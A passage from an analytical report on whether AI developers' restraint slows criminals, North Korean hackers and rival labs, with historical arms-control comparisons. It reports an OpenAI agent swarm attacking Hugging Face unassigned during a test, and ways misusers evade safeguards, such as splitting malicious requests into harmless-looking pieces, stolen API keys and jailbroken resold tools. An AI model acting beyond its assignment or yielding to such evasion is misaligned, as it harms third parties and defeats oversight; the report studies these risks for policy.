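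Restraint by a leader can weaken distillation and slow copying, but it can do nothing about followers' own research.

### What defenders can do with the delay

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" in 2025 for the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread to nearly everyone. She argued that governments and companies should use this time to prepare for the spread. In her view, keeping a capability out of the wrong hands permanently would require ever more intrusive controls, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders.

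The buffer helps defend against hacking because attackers can use a flaw on the day a model finds it, while defenders need time to write, test and install a repair. Soon after the Discord leak, Fortune (2026) warned that AI now finds and exploits flaws so quickly that it may leave defenders exposed. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would probably have benefited first.

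Repairing a flaw can reveal it to attackers. The web browser Firefox publishes its code, so anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong before the update reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such repairs to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from the victim. Mythos's partners found thousands of flaws, and each published repair could give an attacker a similar clue. The head start therefore protects people who update quickly much better than those who don't.

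The main objection to withholding models is that it keeps them from defenders too. Anthropic partly agrees. It estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but its programme had reached about 200 organisations by June. A hospital outside the programme benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it can't use Mythos to check its own patient records system. When the US government suspended Anthropic's most capable models in June, even vetted defenders temporarily lost access.

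Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to answer the objection by letting security teams apply for fewer restrictions. This favours large organisations with time for paperwork, and vetting can turn away a volunteer who maintains an important piece of free software alone. Open-weight models have an advantage here because defenders can run them privately without anyone's permission, but so can attackers. Once an open model is good enough to help the volunteer, it can also be used to attack software that nobody has checked.

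## What criminal groups and North Korean hackers use now

Criminals and North Korean hackers appear to use mostly the same AI models as everyone else. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) notes that criminal forums sell their own AI tools, but that hackers still rely on commercial models. Much like other users, they most often ask for research and help with technical problems.

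OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people adding AI to routines they already had. One example is a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. OpenAI added in February 2026 that some groups use different models at different stages, so no single company sees the whole operation.

### False accounts, stolen keys and criminal brands

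Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in North Korea, and they close criminals' accounts when they find them. But people can open accounts under false names. Google found publicly available programs that register accounts in bulk or pool many accounts behind one connection. Its most detailed examples involved hackers linked to China, but criminal groups could download the same programs.

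Others steal paying customers' API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. Many companies accidentally leave these keys in apps or published code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that a thief who finds one gets free computing power, and that the thief's activity appears to be the owner's. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties and media for a month.

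Brokers also sell stolen keys to resellers, who offer cheap access to the public. Some resellers cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their passwords.

The AI tools sold on criminal forums are mostly built on other developers' models. WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, was reportedly built on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found that newer tools sold under the same name ran on xAI's Grok and on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a custom model, used commercial models, including Google's Gemini. Buyers are paying for anonymity and for instructions that get round a model's refusals.

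Sandra Joyce's *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* describes a maturing market for such tools. There is still no public evidence that a criminal group has trained a capable model from scratch.

### Extortion with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes an extortionist who stole data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. The extortionist used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, to help break in, choose what to steal and decide how much to demand.

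A year later Anthropic found several people working this way and suspected they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a loose collective that steals data and demands money not to leak it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. In another attack they started with a single stolen credential and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. When they found a victim's AI keys, they switched their own work to those keys, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

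The model mainly added speed and labour. An affiliate could tell it to find valuable data in a system he didn't understand, then let it write and run programs until it found the data, so one person could attack many companies at once. But Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique, and that people still chose the targets and handled the money. In several of the most serious break-ins, a human directed every step.

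ShinyHunters could have operated without AI, as it had for years. The name first appeared in 2020 on sales of stolen databases, and in 2024 the group offered what it said were the records of 560 million Ticketmaster customers. Without an AI model, the affiliates would probably have needed more skilled people or attacked fewer companies.

AI can matter more to a beginner. Anthropic's 2025 report also describes someone with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that Claude had written. He apparently couldn't have written it himself, but he could have used LockBit's program for producing ransomware, which a disgruntled developer leaked in 2022 and other gangs have used since.

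Two cases in Google's reports suggest that AI is giving experienced criminals more than additional labour. In May 2026, Google described a group that planned to attack many organisations through a software flaw that the makers didn't know about. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped to find the flaw and turn it into a working attack, though it doesn't believe the model was Gemini. Google warned the makers and may have stopped the attack before it began. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* reports that another group, TeamPCP, used an AI coding tool to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours.

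### North Koreans with remote jobs

North Korea sends some of its IT workers to take remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities. They send most of their wages home, and some also steal data or extort their employers. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, titled after the company's name for one group of these workers, reports that the workers have used AI since 2024 to expand and improve the scheme.

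Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how North Korean hackers use AI to get and do jobs under stolen identities. They use it to adapt a CV to an advertised post, put their own faces on stolen identity documents and disguise their accents in interviews. Once hired, they use it to translate messages, answer colleagues and write code. Honest employees do these last three things every day, so a developer that sees only the requests has little reason to refuse them.

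Anthropic (2025) judged that some of these workers couldn't write code or hold a professional conversation in English without Claude. They would probably lose their jobs if they lost access to AI, but the scheme would survive. The American government was already warning employers about thousands of such workers in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. At that time North Korea had to find people with years of technical training, but AI presumably now lets it use less qualified ones.

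North Korean hackers also use AI. Google saw one group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Google thought the resulting collection of attacks would be impractical to manage without AI. Another group uses AI to support the theft of cryptocurrency. But in March 2022, North Korean hackers had already stolen about $600 million from the Ronin network, which handled the money for an online game. AI may let them attack more targets, but they didn't need it for some of their biggest thefts.

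### The missing evidence on open-weight models

The best-documented case of hackers using an open-weight model involves Russian military intelligence rather than a criminal group or North Korea. In 2025 APT28, one of its hacking units, attacked Ukraine with malware that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write its commands. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) treats such malware, which calls on a model while running, as a new phase in the misuse of AI.

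The model added little in that case. It produced instructions for gathering files and information about the victim's computer, which an experienced programmer could have written beforehand. Generating new wording each time might make the malware harder to recognise. APT28 used a copy of Qwen on Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access. APT28 could have avoided that risk by running the model on its own machine.

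A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system used other models, running on the service's own computers, so closing the consultant's Anthropic account ended the design help but had no effect on the system.

Public examples of criminals doing the same are scarce. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used an open-weight model from OpenAI, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google reported in September 2026 that attackers were using both commercial and open-weight models to study flaws and develop malware, but had not yet automated the whole process of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real attacks.

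The scarcity may reflect what AI companies can observe more than what criminals do. Anthropic can see how people misuse Claude, and OpenAI how they misuse ChatGPT, but neither can see a model running on a gang's own computer. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure does not measure how many criminals chose another company's model or a downloaded one, or escaped detection.

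Google sees somewhat more because its investigators also examine victims' computers. In the case involving a previously unknown flaw, they suspected that the attackers had used AI because their program contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Such evidence suggests that someone used a model but seldom shows which one, and a careful criminal can remove it.

The selection of cases can also make AI look more important than it is. Anthropic says its September examples are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. Six months earlier, Microsoft had seen hackers experimenting with AI that acts by itself, but not at scale. Both companies sell AI, so they have commercial reasons to show that they police it well. Nobody publishes a comparable list of crimes committed without AI.

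Lawfare argues that open-weight models are already good enough for much of this work. It describes a hacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and relied on them for the expertise. It claims that Qwen 3.6, which a person can run at home, could now automate the same attack as fully, and that its safeguards are easy to remove. This is an expert's judgement rather than a recorded crime, but it is consistent with tests that put the best open models a few months behind the best closed ones.

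### What has made gangs change course

Ransomware gangs have changed their behaviour several times in response to events, but never, as far as is known, because a technology company showed restraint. On 7 May 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which then shut down a pipeline carrying almost half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the FBI later recovered roughly half of it. Within a week XSS, a major Russian-language criminal forum, banned ransomware advertisements. Its administrator complained that the subject was attracting too much attention. Another large forum, Exploit, did the same the day after XSS's ban.

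DarkSide announced that it was closing and blamed American pressure and the loss of its servers. In July a gang called BlackMatter appeared with very similar software and promised not to attack critical infrastructure. In September it attacked a grain cooperative in Iowa. In November BlackMatter closed and another gang, BlackCat, began operating. The FBI said in 2022 that many of BlackCat's developers and money launderers had links to the two earlier gangs.

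The forum bans changed where gangs advertised more than what they did. Some recruited on the same forums by asking for "penetration testers", the ordinary term for people who test a company's defences with its permission. Others moved to RAMP, a new forum that was open to ransomware gangs until the FBI seized it in January 2026.

Pressure can even remove the few limits that gangs set themselves. In December 2023 the FBI seized BlackCat's websites and gave hundreds of victims a way to unlock their files. BlackCat responded by telling its affiliates, the outside hackers who used its software, that they could now attack hospitals. According to an American government advisory, health care organizations were the most common of the nearly 70 victims whose data the gang leaked over the next two months. One affiliate then attacked Change Healthcare, which handles payments for much of the American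 health system. The company paid $22 million, and BlackCat's leaders apparently disappeared with the money without paying the affiliate.

The action against LockBit did more lasting damage. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency and police from other countries took over the gang's website. They used it to mock the gang and to show affiliates that the police had their details. They also revealed that LockBit had kept data from victims who paid, despite promising to delete it. In May they named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as the gang's leader. The agency reported that the number of affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and that average monthly attacks in Britain had dropped by 73%.

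LockBit had a new website within a week and released a new version of its software in September 2025. Many of its affiliates had joined other gangs. Even so, exposing LockBit's lies gave victims of every gang less reason to pay.

Chainalysis's estimates of worldwide ransom payments help show whether gangs have pulled back or only changed their names, because the estimates cover payments to gangs under any name.

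| Year | Ransom payments | Notable events |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $1.1 billion | Colonial Pipeline, forum bans |
| 2022 | About $650 million | Russia invades Ukraine, and Conti, a leading gang, breaks up |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | Gangs exploit a flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files |
| 2024 | About $890 million | Police action against LockBit, collapse of BlackCat |
| 2025 | About $820 million | Claimed victims rise by about half |

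The gangs' income fell in 2022 but more than recovered the next year. The later decline has lasted longer. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $814 million and has since raised it. It usually raises its totals as it identifies more of the gangs' accounts, so the figure for 2025 may still rise.

Gangs did not attack less in 2025. If they had 50% more victims and took 8% less money, their average income per victim fell by almost 40%. Gangs exaggerate their successes, so the true fall may be smaller. But Coveware, a company that negotiates with gangs on behalf of victims, found that the share of its clients who paid fell from 85% in early 2019 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Better backups, distrust of the gangs and advice from the police probably all contributed. By paying less often, victims reduced the expected gain from an attack for every gang, whatever its name or choice of AI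 model.

North Korea's job scheme has also adapted. American police have raided many of the "laptop farms" where accomplices keep company computers running so that the North Korean workers seem to be in the United States. In July 2025 a court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years for running one that helped North Koreans work at more than 300 companies. By then Google had noticed the workers applying for more jobs in Europe. Prosecution makes the scheme riskier for accomplices, but prosecutors can't reach the government in Pyongyang.

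### Which restraint would reach these tools

| What they use | Slower training | Stricter access | No new open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts in false names | Still work, but improve more slowly | Many users lose access, at least for a while | Little effect |
| Stolen keys | Same | Helps only if someone notices the unusual use | Little effect |
| Criminal tools built on commercial models | Same | Sellers have to find another model | Fewer replacements |
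| Models already downloaded | Still work | No effect | Still work, but better replacements come more slowly or not at all |

Slower training would deny these groups only improvements in AI models. Almost all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its less capable models, and the only misuse it found on Mythos or Fable was one distillation campaign. But recent improvements seem to have mattered. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-backed group that let AI carry out attacks largely by itself. Ten months later it reported finding the same method in every class of hacker it had investigated, down to individuals. Free software for directing such attacks helped the method spread, but the software is of little use without a model that can complete a long task.

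Stricter access would affect the best-documented cases. One Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed. The case shows that some criminals want the newest models and that developers can sometimes keep those criminals from getting them.

Restrictions on models already on sale work less well. Anthropic closed the accounts of a reseller that served scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The reseller was back within days, using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacker, but did so less consistently when he split the work into harmless-looking pieces. North Korea's remote workers hardly need to disguise their requests, so employers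 that check applicants' identities are better placed to stop them than AI developers are.

Ending open-weight releases would disrupt few of the recorded cases today, although it might disrupt many unrecorded ones. It would matter more if commercial developers got better at excluding criminals, because more criminals would then turn to downloaded models. Chinese developers would have to stop releasing open-weight models too. The copies already in circulation would still be good enough for writing fraudulent messages, though less reliable than the best closed models at working through a company's network unaided.

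## What the cases have in common and where they differ

At least 70 armed groups promised to give up landmines, while ransomware gangs and North Korean hackers kept using whatever AI models they could get. That difference depended on the leaders' restraint, but also on whether outsiders had another supplier, what made the technology hard to get, what they wanted it for, and whether anyone could check who was keeping a promise.

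| Case | Who withheld what | Could others check? | Other suppliers | Main obstacle for outsiders | What outsiders wanted | Did they stop, slow down or gain ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | The United States gave up its own weapons | Barely | Many, for germs and equipment | Skill | Military power, or mass killing | The Soviet Union gained a lead, Iraq stopped under compulsion, and terrorist groups failed for other reasons |
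| Nuclear technology | The United States halted reprocessing, and suppliers refused sensitive sales | Mostly | Few, plus the Khan network | Material, and the skill to make it | Security and survival | Most stopped or lost time, but Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb |
| Landmines | Treaty members gave up making, using and selling them | Yes, by visiting | Anyone with explosives | Very little | Recognition and local support, or military advantage | Many groups stopped, and others carried on |
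| AI chips | The United States refused to sell chips, and the Netherlands and Japan restricted chipmaking machines | Partly | Few makers, many smugglers and landlords | Material | Their own advanced models | Chinese laboratories lost months, Russia and Iran are further behind, and gangs hardly noticed |
| Finished AI models | OpenAI and Anthropic held back their strongest | Only that the model was not on sale | Rival developers | A copyable file that costs a great deal to produce | A rival product, or better hacking | Followers needed between two weeks and more than half a year |
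| AI used by criminals and North Korea | Developers refused requests and closed accounts | Only the developers | Resellers, stolen keys, free models | A copyable file | Mostly money | They carried on and worked faster, though ransom payments fell |

Chinese companies feature in two of the rows because researchers have measured them best, not because they resemble a gang or a rogue state.

### Setting an example

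Setting an example did little by itself in the hardest cases. Kroenig found no link between the size of the American nuclear arsenal and other states' pursuit of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States had ended its own. Chip controls and account bans, which were not meant to set an example, have not led the people they target to show similar restraint.

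American disinformation about a secret programme now looks like a weaker excuse for the Soviet expansion. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told Congress that a double agent was still passing on the disinformation after November 1969, but that Washington had ended the operation by mid-1971, before the Central Committee approved the expansion. His interviews with former officials and senior scientists convinced him that the deception had not affected the decision. He relied heavily on people's memories, because the Central Committee papers available to him begin in 1986 and never mention the deception. If he is right, Soviet leaders saw a largely honest example of restraint and ignored it. He adds that no other country had a biological weapons programme when the Soviet one began, so it had not needed a foreign threat to start.

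The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes the analyst David Shorr, who knows nobody who thinks arms cuts would cause "a spontaneous change of heart" in Iran or North Korea. Like Knopf, he expects cuts to work indirectly, by winning other governments' support for pressure on both countries. Knopf adds in the Belfer Center summary that governments that feel unfairly treated may withhold that support even when giving it would make them safer.

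Armed groups are the main counter-example to the claim that determined actors aren't moved by the example of others, though Geneva Call had to seek these groups out. There are two smaller counter-examples in AI: the student who decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, and Z.ai, which delayed its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks. One could object that none of these actors was as determined as the Soviet leadership, but if "determined" only means that someone carried on regardless, the claim is true by definition.

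Prior investment is a more independent measure of determination, but it predicts the results badly. Some rebels had laid mines for years before giving them up, and the student had already trained his model. Iraq had no biological programme to give up, yet it began one in 1974, five years after the American renunciation. The outsiders' aims predict the results better than their prior investment does.

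### Refusing to supply

Refusal to supply seems to have achieved more, above all with nuclear technology, which few countries could sell. *Proliferation and the logic of the nuclear market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that the market explains why there are nine nuclear powers rather than the 25 or more that some analysts predicted. When suppliers compete, buyers can play them off against one another. The great powers try to limit the trade, and Gheorghe expects them to succeed most when one power dominates and least when there are several great powers, especially if they are bitter rivals.

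Hymans (2013) would give the suppliers less credit. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, he counts 17 serious attempts to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded when he wrote, and those three took about 17 years. Hymans points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and export controls were weak until the early 1990s, well after the slowdown began, so he instead blames rulers who meddled in technical decisions and preferred flatterers to competent engineers. Lack of money doesn't explain the failures, since the countries that failed were on average richer at the start than those that succeeded.

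Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that controls become less effective as tools improve and information spreads, which is another reason for doubt. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he dates that change for centrifuges to the 1970s and 1980s.

Bad management and refused sales could easily have worked together. Kemp accepts that technical barriers can aggravate a state's internal weaknesses, and says those weaknesses held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Hymans describes Iraq as dependent on unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers, the kind a buyer is left with once reputable firms have refused. This combination may explain why refusal delayed badly organised states so much longer than capable ones.

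In the other cases, the number of alternative suppliers seems to matter more than whether the thing withheld is physical. Mines are physical, but groups can make their own, so closing the factories delayed few people. Only a few companies make the best AI chips, but Chinese buyers can get them from smugglers or use them in foreign data centres, and the leading Chinese laboratories seem to have lost months rather than years. With biological weapons, Aum Shinrikyo mainly lacked practical skill, which suppliers could not have withheld.

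A model is only a file, but outsiders have to wait for an equivalent as long as the company that built it keeps it secure and nobody else has matched it. Six months after Mythos Preview was announced, downloadable models had apparently still not caught up with it. The wait usually ends when another developer with enough chips trains an equivalent model, so chips are still a physical bottleneck for developers, though not for users.

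### Approval, money and survival

Groups that need approval are easier to influence than groups that don't, but needing approval doesn't guarantee restraint. Konaev and Fazal (2018), in *Can International Humanitarian Law Restrain Armed Groups?*, found that militarily strong separatist groups were almost 60% more likely to renounce landmines than weak ones. Both want foreign recognition, but strong groups have other weapons, while weak ones may feel defenceless without mines. Renouncing mines is also unlikely to bring recognition. It more reliably brings help with clearing mines and treating the injured.

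A group that wants approval must also be able to show that it has earned it. The Free Aceh Movement, which fought for independence from Indonesia, refused to sign because the Indonesian government would not let monitors in, and the group feared it could not disprove a false accusation. The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and got credit for signing while it violated the treaty. A desire for approval can therefore lead to either restraint or better concealment, depending on how easily others can check.

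Even governments with plenty of legitimacy may put survival first, as Finland, Poland and the Baltic states did when they took back the right to use mines. Threats against states that fear for their survival have had mixed results. South Korea and Taiwan gave in to American pressure over nuclear reprocessing, while Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Kemp considers isolated states the difficult cases because they have few good relationships to lose.

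Ransomware gangs respond to costs and threats, but often by changing their names or targets, as DarkSide and BlackCat did. Victims' growing refusal to pay has had a more lasting effect. Unlike the gangs, Aum Shinrikyo did not want profit from its weapons. It did not want approval either, though fear of the police constrained it a little.

### Where AI departs from the older cases

The most important difference is that AI models can be copied. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reports that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Bomb designs can be copied too, but Libya had one and never came close to a bomb, because it still needed uranium, factories and competent engineers. A downloaded model works the same day, so the mismanagement that ruined so many weapons programmes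 would do much less to stop a gang from using one. Copying also makes late discovery nearly useless. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that if inspectors detect a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model, they can inform governments but not give them a useful warning.

Commercial demand for AI is also much greater. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that biological and chemical weapons had little strategic value, that nuclear weapons had purely military value, and that AI offers large military and economic gains together. This understates the commercial value of nuclear technology, since reactor exporters competed so hard in the 1970s that President Ford complained about it. But the biological weapons Nixon renounced had no commercial market, whereas a company that withholds a model gives up sales to hundreds of millions of possible customers. Nixon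 could also end the American programme with one announcement, because the government owned it. Private companies do most frontier AI work, and several of them would have to make the same decision.

Useful and harmful uses overlap in most of these technologies, but to different degrees. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, consider how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how far the civilian economy relies on the same technology. Daley illustrates the difference with a missile silo, which is easy to recognise, and a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent. Inspecting the fermenter may also reveal trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places large computing clusters between the two, because they are big enough to find but may serve researchers, paying customers and intelligence agencies at once. A model running on a criminal's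 own server is harder to judge than any of these, because it takes up little space and looking for a flaw to repair is almost the same task as looking for one to exploit.

AI followers also catch up much faster than nuclear ones. Comparisons can exaggerate the difference, because the 17 years Hymans reports run from the start of a project to its first bomb, while researchers measure an AI follower's lag from the leader's success. By the second measure, the Soviet Union was four years behind the United States, Pakistan about 45 and North Korea 61. The best Chinese AI models are six to seven months behind, and the best downloadable models trail by a similar amount. The Soviet case is especially relevant because Soviet spies had penetrated the American bomb project. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord sees that espionage as a warning and expects rival AI teams to stay close behind even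 a developer with wartime security.

### The limits of six cases

The six cases are not independent tests. Three of them involve many of the same companies, models and hackers over the same few years, and their results could look different in another year. Much of the evidence about withheld models and misuse comes from the developers themselves. The nuclear row combines at least 17 weapons projects over half a century, so splitting it up would change the count of successes and failures.

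Fame also influenced the choice of cases. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says it concentrates on nuclear precedents partly because AI researchers already have intuitions about them. Maas, who studies AI governance, has listed about 160 possible cases of delayed or abandoned technology, many of which still need investigation. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) adds that many people at the time thought some of these technologies were inevitable. Famous cases probably make restraint look less effective than it is, because historians pay more attention to secret Soviet programmes than to weapons nobody built. On the other hand, some of the unbuilt technologies may simply have been bad ideas, in which case abandoning them took little restraint.

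Nobody can observe what would have happened without restraint. Hatz reports that nuclear scholars make the same complaint, since they have only one history to study. Any estimate of how long export controls delayed Pakistan, whether five years or fifteen, depends on a guess about how fast Khan would have worked without them. The AI cases are slightly easier to assess, because several developers release comparable models within months of each other and someone can measure the gap. But no one knows how good GLM-5.3 would have been at hacking in August if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale in April.

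## What the cases imply for proposals to pause or slow AI

A gang that loses access to one company's model can switch to another's, so a slowdown's effect on outsiders depends mainly on how many suppliers take part. In 2026 people tried or proposed five main designs. Anthropic delayed a model on its own. Its chief executive, Amodei, and many AI company employees wanted developers in democracies to slow down together. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* centers on a verified pause by the United States and China. Other campaigners want a treaty that caps the training of AI models everywhere. The fifth design lets developers keep building stronger models but restricts who can use them.

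| Design | Criminal groups | Terrorist groups | Rogue states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company slows | Use another company's model | Same | Lose a chance to steal weights, if the company improves its security |
| Companies in democracies slow | Get better free models later, if Chinese developers slow too | Same | Have less to copy or steal |
| The United States and China pause | Keep today's models but get few better ones | Get no new help, if the pause starts early enough | Same, though they can continue their own research |
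| A treaty caps training | Same as under a US-China pause | Same | Also struggle to get chips, if inspectors can trace them |
| Development continues, but with restricted release | Wait for a free equivalent | Same | Have a stronger reason to steal weights |

### One company slowing alone

Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment with human values and intentions. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* adds that the company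 had moved dozens of employees to security and safety work, was moving over 100 more, and was setting up restricted computing clusters to make its designs harder to steal.

The delay itself should hardly affect outsiders, who can use a competitor's model in the meantime. The security work matters more, especially against a state such as North Korea, which could never afford to train a frontier model but might steal one. Anthropic could in principle have done that work without the delay, though it says it needed the time.

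The delay could, however, let Chinese companies narrow the gap with American ones. WPXI reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size. It also reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks as it made in three months the year before.

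Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one company would mostly change who leads. According to Quartz (2026), the company thinks a credible slowdown needs several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others have stopped. Most of that objection doesn't apply to a delay as short as six weeks, but so short a delay also can't hold outsiders back for long.

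### Companies in democracies slowing together

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees so that they could check its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

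Two developments had persuaded Amodei. AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test, though no one had assigned them to do so. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable would greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for alignment research.

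His November essay turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The law would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and block the training or deployment of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, supports much of this but says companies have not given evaluators all the access that "employee-like" implies, partly to protect trade secrets.

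The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which AI company employees signed, also asked governments to act. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the risks. If pacing becomes necessary, they would define when automated AI research is dangerous, then encourage companies that pass that threshold to move resources to safer work. They also want any policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories and countries, which is difficult if the policy doesn't reach the less cautious ones.

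A slowdown of this kind would affect criminals only indirectly. They get most of their downloadable models from Chinese companies, which would not take part, so it would delay those models only to the extent that the companies depend on American progress. According to ChinaTalk, they depend on it for more than distillation. Followers can, for example, wait a few months and buy specialised training data for a fraction of what the leaders paid, and they can adopt efficient methods that the leaders have already tested.

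ChinaTalk also argues that leading developers would lose less of their lead than people expect. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing power loses a smaller share of its progress. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

The Toda Peace Institute objects that a risk as large as the one Amodei describes needs rules that cover more than a single group of democracies. It wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification, and it wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to have a central role in setting standards. This approach might make the rules look fairer, as Knopf argued about nuclear disarmament, but it would take longer than an agreement among a few companies.

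### How quickly a follower catches up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses an economic model to study how long a leading country could afford to stop. A follower advances each month through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader:

**follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)**

The levels run from 0, for AI that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts six months behind, at about −0.058, when the leader is at 0. Gan sets δ at 0.106, so diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month. At first, this raises the follower's level by about 0.0062 a month, while its own research adds about 0.0014, so diffusion provides 81% of its initial progress.

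If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes and must rely more and more on its own slower research. The follower takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

These numbers describe a hypothetical scenario and are not estimates for any real country. Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. He then chose δ and the follower's research speed to reproduce them, and the 81% follows from those choices. In a simpler version of the model with the same 12-month catch-up, the 81% would become about 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

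A leader that slows down keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In this scenario, the follower's research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full speed, so the leader could slow down a lot. But the follower may be developing dangerous AI too. Gan assumes that if both countries race, there is an 80% chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%.

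That large improvement depends on assuming that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the same pause reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%, because the follower continues with less safety research. Some rules for the leader's own companies increase the danger. A ceiling on monthly risk, for example, raises the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it delays the leader near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up.

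### An outsider with no research of its own

A ransomware gang does almost no AI research. Gan doesn't calculate what would happen to such an actor, but his equation gives an answer if its own research is zero and the frontier is frozen:

**share of the original gap that remains = e^(−δ × months)**

The middle column below uses Gan's δ of 0.106. The last column supposes that stricter access and better security cut it by half.

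| Months since the frontier froze | Gap remaining | Gap remaining if diffusion is half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 73% |
| 12 | 28% | 53% |
| 24 | 8% | 28% |
| 36 | 2% | 15% |

The gang gets closer and closer to the frozen level but never passes it, because it has nothing of its own to add.

The same equation shows how slowing AI differs from restricting access to it. If the leaders advance at a steady speed, the gang eventually settles 1 ÷ 0.106, or about 9.4, months behind them. If the leaders slow to half speed, the gang still ends up 9.4 months behind, but it improves only half as fast and the gap in capability is half as wide. If the leaders instead keep their original speed but halve the rate of diffusion, the gang falls almost 19 months behind but eventually improves as fast as they do.

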